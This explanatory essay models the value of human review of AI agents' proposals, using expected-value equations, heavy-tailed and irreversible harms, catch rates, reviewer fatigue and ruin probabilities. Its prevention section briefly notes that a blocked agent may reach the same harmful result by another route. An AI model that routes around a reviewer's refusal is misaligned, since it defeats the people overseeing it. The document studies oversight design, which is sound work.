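# Why a few rejections can carry most of the value of human review when harms are heavy-tailed or irreversible

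## What the argument claims and how to value a reviewer

Human review of AI systems, or human oversight, means that a person checks what a system proposes before it takes effect. It matters most for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agent software commonly includes an approval gate, which pauses the program at a risky action until a person approves or refuses it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes this gate as the standard safety response across agent frameworks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives two reasons for it. An agent's mistakes can be serious or irreversible, and testers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Legislators often require effective oversight too, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*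 (2024).

Reviewers, however, approve almost everything. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the writer Cory Doctorow drew the pessimistic conclusion that when the machine is usually right, the job of checking its decisions turns into "just press the green button". Is a reviewer who approves at least 97% of proposals worth anything?

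The argument is that a reviewer who rejects only a handful of proposals can still be worth a great deal. Most proposals are harmless, and most of the harmful ones would do modest damage, but a very few could do enormous or irreparable damage. If the reviewer rejects those few, the damage prevented can outweigh both the hours spent on review and the good proposals rejected by mistake. Whether it does depends on quantities that need to be defined.

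### Terms

A *proposal* is an action or plan, from an AI system or a person, that takes effect only if someone approves it. A doctor's prescription is a proposal because the patient gets the drug only if a pharmacist fills it. A *rejection*, or veto, is a reviewer's refusal that stops a proposal from taking effect, as when the pharmacist notices a tenfold overdose and won't dispense it.

Suppose a pharmacist reviews 1,000 prescriptions in a month, 10 of them dangerous, and refuses 7 of the dangerous ones and 4 sound ones. The *approval rate*, the share of proposals a reviewer lets through, is 98.9%. The *catch rate*, the share of harmful proposals the reviewer rejects, is 70%. The 4 refused sound prescriptions are *false rejections*, rejections of proposals that would have done good, such as an unusual but correct dose that a patient needed. A colleague who refused 11 sound prescriptions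 and no dangerous ones would have the same approval rate but a catch rate of zero. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly recommends that organisations deploying agents track both how often reviewers override the system and how often they notice deliberately planted errors.

*Expected loss* is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. In an example from *The Value of Information in War*, someone goes out in a $500 suit without an umbrella on a day with a 10% chance of rain heavy enough to ruin the suit. The expected loss is $50, but the actual loss is either $500 or nothing, and on nine such days in ten an umbrella would look like a waste.

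A *heavy-tailed* distribution (often called "fat-tailed", a looser term) is one whose extreme values are far more likely than under a bell curve or an exponential. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since the average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall and most are within 10 inches of that, whereas fortunes differ by orders of magnitude. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, formally defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability that a value exceeds x, divided by e^(−μx), grows without bound as x increases, for every positive μ. If the harm from accidents is heavy-tailed, the worst of a thousand accidents can do more harm than the other 999 combined, whereas with a light tail it would be much like the other bad ones.

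An *irreversible* outcome is one that nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense after noticing it. A deleted photograph can be recovered from a computer's recycle bin, but it may be unrecoverable after someone empties the bin. Anthropic graded the harm in its agent's sessions from 0 to 10 on a scale that combines size with reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live business database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A large harm can be reversible and a small one permanent. For example, a bank may recover a large mistaken transfer, while a small lost keepsake stays lost.

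### The value equation

Let p be the share of proposals that would do harm, L the mean harm that one of those does, and G the mean benefit of a harmless proposal. If nobody reviews anything, every proposal takes effect and the average result per proposal is

(1 − p)·G − p·L

Now add a reviewer with catch rate r, who also refuses a share f of the harmless proposals and costs c per review. The harmless proposals deliver only the fraction 1 − f of their benefit, and the harmful ones do only the fraction 1 − r of their damage:

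(1 − p)·(1 − f)·G − p·(1 − r)·L − c

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the value of review per proposal:

V = p·r·L − (1 − p)·f·G − c

That is the harm prevented, minus the benefit lost to false rejections, minus the cost of reviewing.

Suppose one proposal in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001). The reviewer catches half of the harmful ones (r = 0.5) and rejects 2% of the rest (f = 0.02), a harmless proposal is worth $100, and a review costs $1. If the mean harm is $1,000,000, the reviewer prevents 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500 of harm per proposal. Subtracting about $2 for false rejections (0.999 × 0.02 × $100) and $1 for the review leaves V at about $497. If the mean harm is $1,000, the reviewer prevents only 50 cents of harm per proposal, and V is about −$2.50. The decision logs would look the same in both cases, with just under 98 of every 100 proposals approved and 40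 of every 41 rejections falling on harmless proposals. Here V becomes positive once the mean harm passes roughly $6,000.

A catch rate of one half may be generous. Paid testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, review in the million-dollar case is worth about $133 per proposal instead of $497, which is still a very good return on a dollar.

V is also limited, because it compares review only with approving everything, when the owner of a system could instead choose not to run it.

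| Mean harm L | Value of review V | Average result, no review | Average result, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$2.50 | +$98.90 | +$96.40 |
| $100,000 | +$47.00 | −$0.10 | +$46.90 |
| $1,000,000 | +$497.00 | −$900.10 | −$403.10 |

At a mean harm of $1,000,000, review saves $497 per proposal but the system still loses $403, so the owner should switch the system off unless the reviewer can catch more than about 90% of harmful proposals. At $100,000, the system roughly breaks even without the reviewer and is worth having with one. A large V can therefore mean that the reviewer is valuable or that the system is too dangerous to use.

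The equation belongs to signal detection theory, the standard account of how an observer tells a signal from noise. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the theory to people working with automatic classifiers and assigns a separate value to each of the four combinations of signal or noise with the response "signal" or "noise". The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well the observer tells the two apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before responding "signal". A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious raises both r and f. To raise r alone, the reviewer needs to get better at telling signal from noise or have better information.

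The stakes determine where the criterion should lie. If the evidence leaves a reviewer with probability q that a proposal is harmful, refusing it is the better bet when q·L exceeds (1 − q)·G, or equivalently when q exceeds G/(G + L). With G at $100 and L at $1,000, the reviewer should refuse anything with more than a 1-in-11 chance of harm. With L at $1,000,000 the threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000, so a sensible reviewer refuses many proposals that are almost certainly harmless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, explains its measures using an example with a catch rate of 99% and a false-rejection rate of 58%. In the worked example, a reviewer with those rates would be worth about $931 per proposal at the higher stakes, despite rejecting more than half of the harmless proposals, and would lose about $58 per proposal at the lower stakes. Human monitors may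 set their criterion far from the right place, since according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) their judgement depends on the downsides they perceive, and an interruption is easier to perceive than a disaster that has not happened.

Turan uses the same lopsided penalties to test a guard, a program that decides which of an agent's actions need a person's attention. Sending a safe action to the reviewer carries a penalty of 1, and letting a forbidden one run carries a penalty of 50. The aim is to minimize the expected penalty, even if that lowers accuracy. On 125 deliberately hard actions, the policy with the lowest penalty sent nearly everything to the reviewer. Turan notes that this result is due to the chosen ratio of 50 to 1.

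The equation treats r as a constant, but in Turan's simulation the reviewer becomes less reliable as the workload grows. The reviewer is flawless for a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, against 42% when the guard sent only 64% of actions. Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so the percentages are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Each extra review costs a dollar and also leaves the reviewer slightly less attentive for the next. The amount of review a system needs can be measured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems only 0.3 points apart in unaided accuracy, where people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's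 to reach the same reliability.

### Why bits miss the stakes

The information in a reviewer's decisions is a poor measure of the reviewer's contribution because it ignores what was at stake. By that measure, a reviewer who rarely rejects anything contributes almost nothing. Rejecting 1 proposal in 100 carries about 0.08 bits per proposal (−0.01·log₂0.01 − 0.99·log₂0.99), while picking one of eight equally likely options carries 3 bits, about 37 times as much, even if the options are logos and the rejection prevented a factory fire. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, made this point in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. If losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, he wrote, the two events carry the same information. Attempts to measure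 steering rather than surprise have the same problem. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts in bits how small a share of possible outcomes ranks as high as the one achieved. One of his examples is a single switch, worth one bit, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. His count uses only the ranking of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explores versions that would include these differences and finds none satisfactory.

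Howard's remedy was to value information by how much it improves the expected outcome of a decision. In his example a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, or its rivals' lowest bid, which may lie anywhere from 0 to 2. Learning the rivals' bid raises expected profit by 27/96, and learning its own costs raises it by 1/96. The range for the rivals' bid is only twice as wide, but learning that bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can do far more with the information. Howard used an imaginary clairvoyant to find the most that any real source of information could be worth, and a faultless reviewer (r = 1, f = 0) sets the same upper limit here. With a mean harm of $1,000, such a reviewer prevents $1 of harm per proposal and so only breaks even if each review costs $1.

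### Three conditions

For a few rejections to account for most of the value of review, three conditions must hold. A few proposals must account for most of the harm (*concentration*), reviewers must catch those proposals (*detection*), and rejecting them must stop the harm (*prevention*).

Detection requires more than a good catch rate. Suppose 999 of 1,000 harmful proposals would each do $1,000 of damage and the other would do just under $1 billion, which keeps the mean at $1,000,000. A reviewer who catches 500 of the small ones has a 50% catch rate, but the review loses $2.50 per proposal. A reviewer who catches only the large one has a 0.1% catch rate, but the review is worth about $996 per proposal. The equation assumes that reviewers catch large harms as often as small ones. If they don't, r must be the share of the harm they catch.

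We have no general reason to expect human reviewers to do well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* finds mixed results, with some operators noticing a machine's errors and others relying on it too heavily. Some failures come from the stage at which a person reviews. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command.

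Prevention fails when the refusal isn't binding, or when the system reaches the same harmful result by another route. Anthropic reports that after its automatic checker blocks an action, Claude "usually" finds a safer way or asks the user, so how much harm the block prevents depends on the exceptions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes an account in which an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds roughly to prevention and epistemic access to detection. The other two concern whether a reviewer who could catch the harm will do so, which is part of r in the equation.

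The concentration of value in a few rejections also affects where to put reviewers. As agents take on longer chains of action, people cannot approve every step, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that they decide at set points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. This works only if dangerous proposals can be recognized in advance.

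No single kind of evidence covers all three conditions. Theory can show how much of the total harm the worst few proposals cause under a given heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Pareto, and why a refusal has option value when it keeps a choice open until more is known. It cannot show that reviewers notice the dangerous proposals. Loss records provide evidence of how concentrated harm is. Experiments in which researchers plant a dangerous proposal measure detection, but they don't test prevention, because usually nothing harmful would have run anyway. Observing everyday review yields approval rates but only indirect hints about catch rates, because nobody knows how many harmful proposals got through. A well-documented case can establish that a particular rejection averted a particular harm, but not how often that happens.

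## Theory: how heavy tails concentrate the value of review

The share of expected loss that comes from the worst few harms varies enormously between distributions, and knowing that harm is heavy-tailed isn't enough to determine it.

### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who, as Nair and colleagues recount, discovered over a century ago that the richest 20% of Italians controlled 80% of the country's property. Let m be the smallest harm that a bad proposal can do. Under a Pareto distribution, the probability that a harm X exceeds some size x (where x is at least m) is

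P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) is the *tail index*, which determines how quickly large harms become rare. If α is 2, harms above $20,000 are a quarter as common as harms above $10,000, and harms above $2 million are a quarter as common as harms above $1 million. If α is 1, doubling the size only halves the frequency. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* proves that only power laws keep the same pattern at every scale. Its exponent is one higher than the tail index, so an exponent of 2.1 there is an α of 1.1 here.

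The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of P(X > x). Between 0 and m the probability is 1, which gives an area of m. Beyond m the curve falls as (m/x)^α, and the area under that part is m/(α − 1) if α is above 1. Adding the two gives

mean = m + m/(α − 1) = αm/(α − 1)

With a smallest harm of $1,000, the mean is $1,500 at α = 3, $2,000 at α = 2 and $7,250 at α = 1.16. At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so expected loss is no longer usable.

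### How much of the loss the worst few cause

Take the worst fraction q of harms, and let x be the size a harm must exceed to be among them. Since q = (m/x)^α, that size is

x = m·q^(−1/α)

Next comes the average harm among those worst cases. For any size y larger than x, the chance that a harm already above x also exceeds y is (m/y)^α divided by (m/x)^α, which is (x/y)^α. That is the Pareto formula again, with x as the new minimum, so the average harm above x is αx/(α − 1). The share of expected loss due to the worst fraction q is that average, times q, divided by the overall mean:

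share = q·[αx/(α − 1)] ÷ [αm/(α − 1)] = q·x/m = q·q^(−1/α) = q^((α − 1)/α)

The minimum m cancels out, so only q and α matter. For example, if α = 1.16 and the minimum is $1,000, the worst 1% of harms are those above about $53,000, and they average about $384,000. They contribute $3,840 of the $7,250 mean harm, or 53%.

| Distribution of harm | Share of the worst 20% | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst 0.1% |
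|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 3 | 34% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 45% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 39% |
| Pareto, α = 1.05 | 93% | 80% | 72% |
| Exponential (light-tailed) | 52% | 5.6% | 0.8% |

The last row uses the corresponding formula for an exponential distribution, q·(1 − ln q).

A Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed at every α, but at α = 3 the worst 1% of harms account for no more of the total loss than they would under an exponential distribution. The Pareto share is larger only for harms rarer than about the worst 1 in 300, which together account for only about 2% of the loss. A reviewer therefore gains nothing special here from stopping the extreme cases. A distribution can be heavy-tailed without having much of its total in the tail, and Nair and colleagues warn that the 80/20 pattern holds only for some classes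 of heavy-tailed distribution.

Knowing that the worst 20% of cases cause 80% of the harm doesn't settle how much the worst 1% cause. Press (2025), in *Pareto's Doubtful 80/20 Rule*, finds three distributions that each put exactly 80% of the total in the top 20% of cases: a Pareto with α = 1.16, a lognormal (whose logarithm follows a bell curve) and a light-tailed gamma. The worst 1% of cases make up 53% of the total under the Pareto, about 26% under the lognormal and about 13% under the gamma. Despite its light tail, the gamma is more concentrated in its worst 1% than a Pareto with α = 2. An argument that a few rejections matter most therefore needs an estimate of the share of harm in the worst cases, not just evidence of a heavy tail.

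Press doubts that the 80/20 rule fits most of the things people apply it to. It implies that the average case in the top 20% is 16 times as large as the average case in the other 80%, which he finds believable for incomes or healthcare costs but not for the productivity of office workers. For the worst 1% of cases to cause 53% of the harm, their average harm must be about 112 times that of the rest. Such a gap is easy to imagine for a programming agent, whose mistakes range from a misnamed file to a wiped customer database, but measuring the tail index requires loss records.

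Real systems also have limits. An agent with a $1 million spending cap can't directly lose $1 billion. If harms follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1.16 and a minimum of $1,000, capping each one at $1 million reduces the worst 1%'s share of total harm from 53% to 34% and the mean harm from $7,250 to about $5,180. With a cap of $1 billion, the share is 48%. Restricting what an agent can do therefore reduces the expected loss and makes the value of review depend less on a few rejections.

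### Counting the rejections

In the worked example, one proposal in a thousand is harmful, so a million proposals include 1,000 harmful ones. At α = 1.16, the worst 1% of those, ten proposals, account for more than half of the expected loss. A reviewer who rejected only those ten would approve 99.999% of all proposals.

The value of a single rejection can be very large too. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a formula for the expected size of the largest of n cases. For 1,000 harms with a minimum of $1,000 and α = 1.16, the largest has an expected size of about $2.6 million, against an expected total of $7.25 million. At α = 3, the largest has an expected size of about $13,500, against a total of $1.5 million. Refusing the worst proposal of the thousand is thus worth over a third of the expected loss at α = 1.16 and under 1% of it at α = 3. (Occasional enormous harms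 pull up the figure of $2.6 million. In a typical batch of a thousand the largest would be nearer $500,000.)

### Two reviewers

Suppose a company can hire one of two reviewers, a generalist or a specialist. The generalist misses the worst 1% of harmful proposals, perhaps because they involve systems the generalist doesn't understand, but catches 90% of the rest. The specialist catches all of the worst 1% and none of the rest. Out of 1,000 harmful proposals, the generalist rejects 891 and the specialist rejects 10.

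At α = 1.16, the specialist prevents 53% of the expected loss. The generalist prevents 90% of the remaining 47%, or about 42% of the total. With a mean harm of $1,000,000 and the other figures from the worked example, including its false rejections, specialist review is worth about $527 per proposal and generalist review about $420.

The specialist prevents more of the expected loss than the generalist only when the tail is very heavy, with α below about 1.19. At α = 1.5 the generalist prevents 71% of the expected loss and the specialist 22%, and at α = 2 they prevent 81% and 10%. Each of the specialist's rejections still prevents far more on average, about 2.2% of the expected loss at α = 1.5, compared with about 0.08% for each of the generalist's. A few rejections can therefore be worth many times more than the others on average without being worth more than all the others together.

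Either way, the ordinary catch rate is misleading, since it is 89.1% for the generalist and 1% for the specialist. The company should look at the *severity-weighted catch rate*, the harm in the proposals a reviewer rejects as a share of the harm in all harmful proposals. If r(x) is the reviewer's catch rate for harms of size x, and E stands for the average over all harmful proposals, the severity-weighted rate is

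R = E[r(X)·X] / E[X]

R replaces r in the value equation. At α = 1.16, R is 42% for the generalist and 53% for the specialist.

The share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch can differ widely from the share of expected loss they prevent. The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If harms followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, the testers would have prevented about 76% of the expected loss by catching the worst 13.6% of commands, but only about 2% by catching the mildest 13.6%.

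### The catastrophe principle

The share formula describes expected loss, but people who run a system also want to know whether a disastrous year would come from many moderately bad approvals or a single terrible one.

Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* illustrates the difference between light and heavy tails with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, which is unusually high, a number of them are probably just over 6 feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one of them is probably a celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle.

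The *catastrophe principle* holds for *subexponential* distributions, a large class of heavy-tailed distributions that includes the Pareto, the lognormal and the heavy-tailed members of the Weibull family. For n independent harms X₁ to Xₙ from the same subexponential distribution,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ~ n·P(X > x) ~ P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as x grows. The total is about as likely to exceed a very high level as the largest single harm is, because when the total gets that high, one harm has almost always done it alone. The second part of the formula is true of light tails as well, since two harms above a very high level are much rarer than one. Only the first part is special to subexponential distributions.

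Suppose two independent harms each have a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of $1,000. The probability that at least one exceeds $100,000 is about 1 in 5,000, while the probability that both exceed $50,000 is 1 in 6.25 million. A total above $100,000 is therefore over a thousand times as likely to come from one harm above that amount as from two harms above $50,000 each.

Under a bell curve, unlike a heavy-tailed distribution, a large total is more likely to come from two large harms than from one extreme harm. Two values that are both at least four standard deviations above average are about 800,000 times as likely as a pair in which one value is at least eight standard deviations above average. The exponential distribution is the boundary between the two patterns, because every way of splitting a given total between two exponential harms is equally likely.

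Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, trace the principle to classic work by Heyde and Nagaev and contrast it with the light-tailed case, where no single value becomes excessively large compared with the others. Insurers care about the principle because it changes how a company goes bankrupt. In ordinary models of ruin, small shocks build up to a large one, whereas in models of catastrophe a single large shock causes the ruin (*Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup*, 2011).

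A reviewer could therefore have prevented almost all of the damage in a disastrous year with one rejection, but can't tell from this result when that proposal will arrive. In *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes*, Wang and Samorodnitsky (2025) study long runs of observations whose random inputs have Pareto-like tails. They prove that when the average of a run strays far from its true mean, in the limit of long runs exactly one input is responsible, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the run. A company that reviews a random tenth of its agent's proposals would therefore have about a one-in-ten chance of reviewing the one that causes the disaster.

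Wang and Samorodnitsky also show how one event distorts later statistics. Suppose the company tracks its average loss over the last 1,000 proposals. After a catastrophe, the average stays high until the catastrophe drops out of the window, about 1,000 proposals later. A manager might conclude from the high average that reviewers had been careless for months when they had made only one mistake.

Harms from different proposals don't all follow the same distribution, since editing a document and transferring money carry different risks. The principle still holds in a weaker form. According to *Large Deviations of Factor Models with Regularly-Varying Tails* (2019), when the variables follow different distributions, the probability of a very large total is of the same order as the probability of one very large term.

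Independence is a more serious assumption. If a flaw in an agent makes it propose the same harmful action in a thousand places, the harms occur together, and rejecting one of the proposals prevents only a thousandth of the damage. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how far the principle extends beyond independent variables and gives examples in which it fails. However, *Clustering of large deviations in heavy-tailed moving averages* (2026) establishes a version for processes with long memory, in which the effect of an input fades slowly.

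The catastrophe principle is also weaker evidence for review than it may seem, because it holds even when the worst harms make up little of the expected loss. Take 1,000 independent harms with α = 3 and a minimum of $1,000, for an expected total of $1.5 million. The total will exceed $1.65 million in roughly one of every 3,000 such batches, nearly always because of a single harm of about $150,000 or more. Yet the worst 0.1% of harms make up only 1% of the expected loss. One rejection would prevent the overrun, but overruns are too rare and too small for this to add much to the expected value of review. For a few rejections to account for most of the value, α has to be close to 1, or the distribution has to be lopsided in some other way.

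### What the reviewer has to do

So far only the extreme cases of the generalist and the specialist have shown what happens when the catch rate varies with severity. A gradual decline does a lot of damage too. Suppose the catch rate is r₀ for the smallest harms and falls as a power of their size:

r(x) = r₀·(m/x)^β

If harms have a Pareto distribution, the severity-weighted catch rate works out to

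R = r₀·(α − 1)/(α − 1 + β)

With r₀ = 90% and β = 0.1, the catch rate drops by about a fifth with each tenfold increase in harm. If the smallest harm is $1,000, the reviewer catches 90% of harms of that size, 71% of $10,000 harms, 57% of $100,000 harms and 45% of $1 million harms. At α = 3 the decline hardly matters, since the ordinary catch rate is 87% and the severity-weighted rate is 86%. At α = 1.16 the ordinary rate still looks good at 83%, but the severity-weighted rate is only 55%.

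The closer α is to 1, the more of the expected loss comes from the worst proposals, and the more harm gets through if a reviewer's catch rate falls as severity rises. The argument for review therefore depends on a catch rate that doesn't fall with severity, and it is stronger if the rate rises. A reviewer who catches only 10% of ordinary harmful proposals but 90% of the worst 1% catches about 11% overall and, at α = 1.16, prevents about 52% of the expected loss.

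Reviewers could find severe harms either easier or harder to catch than minor ones. A command that deletes a company's database may be more conspicuous than one that introduces a small bug, but the largest harms may come from proposals that look routine or that only an expert could understand. We can't tell from the mathematics which is the case.

Heavy tails also lower the probability of harm at which a reviewer should refuse a proposal. Suppose a reviewer thinks a proposal will do at least $10,000 of damage if it goes wrong. The average Pareto harm above a threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, which comes to $72,500 at α = 1.16. If a harmless proposal is worth $100, the reviewer should refuse this one when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 730. A reviewer who used $10,000 as the expected damage would approve it at any chance up to about 1 in 100, which is about seven times too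 high.

Suppose a company measures its severity-weighted catch rate by planting 100 harmful proposals among the real ones, chosen at random from the harms it expects. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 belongs to the worst 1%, and if one does, that single trial determines about half of the result at α = 1.16. The company would learn more by deliberately planting severe proposals, measuring the catch rate at each level of severity, and weighting each rate by that level's share of expected loss. At the same α, a 90% catch rate on the lower 99% of harms can contribute at most 42 percentage points to the final figure, however many of them the company tests.

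## Theory: why irreversible harm justifies rejection even without extreme losses

The heavy-tail argument for review depends on how concentrated harm is. Irreversibility is a separate reason to reject, and it applies even when the worst possible loss is moderate and everyone knows its size.

### Waiting to learn

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete an old customer database. Deleting it saves the company $10,000 in hosting fees this month. By next month the company will know whether anything still depends on the data. With probability 0.9 nothing does, and the deletion saves another $10,000. With probability 0.1 something does, and the company loses $120,000.

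If nobody can restore the database, approval is worth

10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = 7

Approval is better than refusing for good, which is worth 0, but the reviewer can also reject the proposal for now and reconsider it next month. The company then gives up this month's 10 and deletes the database only if it turns out to be unused, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the company could restore the database at no cost, approval would be worth 10 + 9 = 19, because the company would collect the first 10 in every case and never lose the 120.

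| Decision | Database unused (90%) | Database needed (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve, no way to undo | 20 | −110 | 7 |
| Reject for now, decide next month | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Approve, with a free undo | 20 | 10 | 19 |

Rejecting for now beats the irreversible approval by 2, because it costs 10 and avoids an expected loss of 12. With these payoffs, rejecting for now is the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10/120, or about 8.3%. Approval has a negative expected value only when that chance exceeds about 15.4%, so a reviewer should still reject some proposals with a positive expected value for now. This result doesn't depend on a heavy tail, because the loss is capped at 12 times the monthly saving. It also doesn't require the reviewer to dislike risk, because every figure in the last column is a plain average.

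Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for decisions about natural resources. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied it to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He argued that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk.

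*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, presents a simplified version of Arrow and Fisher's model. A government can turn a forest into farmland now or keep it for one more period. It knows what the farmland will yield, but not whether the forest contains very valuable genetic information. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it is worth 320 in total and converting it 140. If the forest proves ordinary, keeping it is worth 60 and converting it is still worth 140. Waiting lets the government take the better option in either case, whereas converting the forest today gives up the chance of 320, and promising to preserve it forever risks getting only 60.

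Waiting is worthwhile only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, as the OECD stresses. Suppose the company has only a 50% chance of finding out during the month whether anything uses the database. If it finds out nothing, deleting the database next month has an expected value of 9 − 12 = −3, so the company keeps it. Waiting is then worth only 4.5, compared with 7 for approving today, so the reviewer should approve. Waiting is better only if the chance of finding out is above 7/9, or about 78%. A reviewer who rejects a proposal and then doesn't investigate it loses the value of acting today without learning anything that could improve the later decision. If a refused proposal never comes back, the refusal is worth 0, which is 7 less than approval.

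*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares two ways economists measure the gain. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the decision-maker postpones, which is 9 here because waiting without learning is worth nothing. Real option value is the net gain from postponing, which is 2, and it is the measure a reviewer should use to decide.

The size of the gain in practice remains unclear, and the OECD found only a handful of attempts to estimate it. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them, but the effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the rest of the world benefits from the forest. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a far bigger effect. The compensation respondents wanted for giving up the chance to learn more for a year came to over 75% of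 what they would pay on average for the improvement. Neither study resembles the review of an agent's proposals, where a reviewer can often learn what is needed in minutes rather than years. A short wait sacrifices little benefit, which should favour rejecting for now.

### Repeated exposure to ruin

The database example is a single decision, but an agent makes thousands. Some harms, such as a bankruptcy or a fatal accident, are called ruin because they end the series of decisions, leaving no later successes to make up for them.

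If each action has a probability p of causing ruin and a reviewer catches a share r of the ruinous ones, the chance of getting through n actions is

(1 − p·(1 − r))ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·p·(1 − r))

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being ruinous, the chance of taking 10,000 unreviewed actions without ruin is about 37%. A reviewer who catches 90% of the ruinous actions raises that chance to about 90%.

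| Catch rate for ruinous actions | Survival over 10,000 actions | Survival over 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 37% | 0.005% |
| 13.6% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Ten thousand actions include one ruinous action on average. If the reviewer rejects only ruinous actions, an average of 0.9 rejections adds 53 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the reviewer approves 99.99% of actions. The second row uses the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands. If people did no better with ruinous actions, review would add only five points.

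The table also shows that a 90% catch rate lets the company take ten times as many actions at the same overall risk. But ruin still becomes practically certain after enough actions if the remaining risk per action stays above some fixed level, however small. Lasting safety requires the risk per action to keep falling, fast enough that the sum of the risks stays finite.

Review can be worth its cost even if ruin does no damage beyond ending the series. Suppose each action earns $100 until ruin occurs. Over 10,000 planned actions, the company can expect to earn about $632,000 without review and $952,000 with a 90% catch rate. Review therefore adds about $32 per proposal, compared with costs of $1 for the review and about $2 for false rejections in the earlier worked example. The expected value equation is correct in this case as long as the harm L includes everything the company would have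 earned after the point of ruin.

Expected value can favour repeated double-or-nothing bets even when they almost always end in ruin. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a coin flip with a 51% chance of winning. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so after ten rounds expected wealth is 1.22 times the starting amount. But the chance of having any money left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. Expected wealth exceeds the starting amount only because the roughly one gambler in 840 who wins every round ends up with 1,024 times the original stake.

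A reviewer who maximizes expected value would approve all ten bets. To reject them, the reviewer needs a further premise, for instance that money matters less to people the more of it they have, or that survival has a value of its own. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the standard remedy, the Kelly criterion, with a more favourable coin. Someone who can guess a coin flip correctly 75% of the time should stake half their money each time. Staking all of it would leave a 76% chance of being broke after five flips. Someone who guesses correctly 51% of the time should stake only 2%. The blog concludes that society should take many bets on new technology but never stake everything on one, however good the odds.

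The risk of ruin therefore supports rejection in two ways. Stopping an action that would cut off future earnings raises the expected total, and almost anyone would accept that as a reason. The case for refusing a bet with a favourable average payoff is weaker, because it depends on what the decision-maker cares about besides the average.

### Learning by asking a mentor

Most algorithms that learn while they act try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which is unacceptable if a single mistake can be irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a more competent mentor instead of experimenting.

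At each step the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Learning theory normally uses the sum or the average, but an agent with a payoff of 0.9999 at each of 10,000 steps has a nearly perfect average and only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how probable it was.

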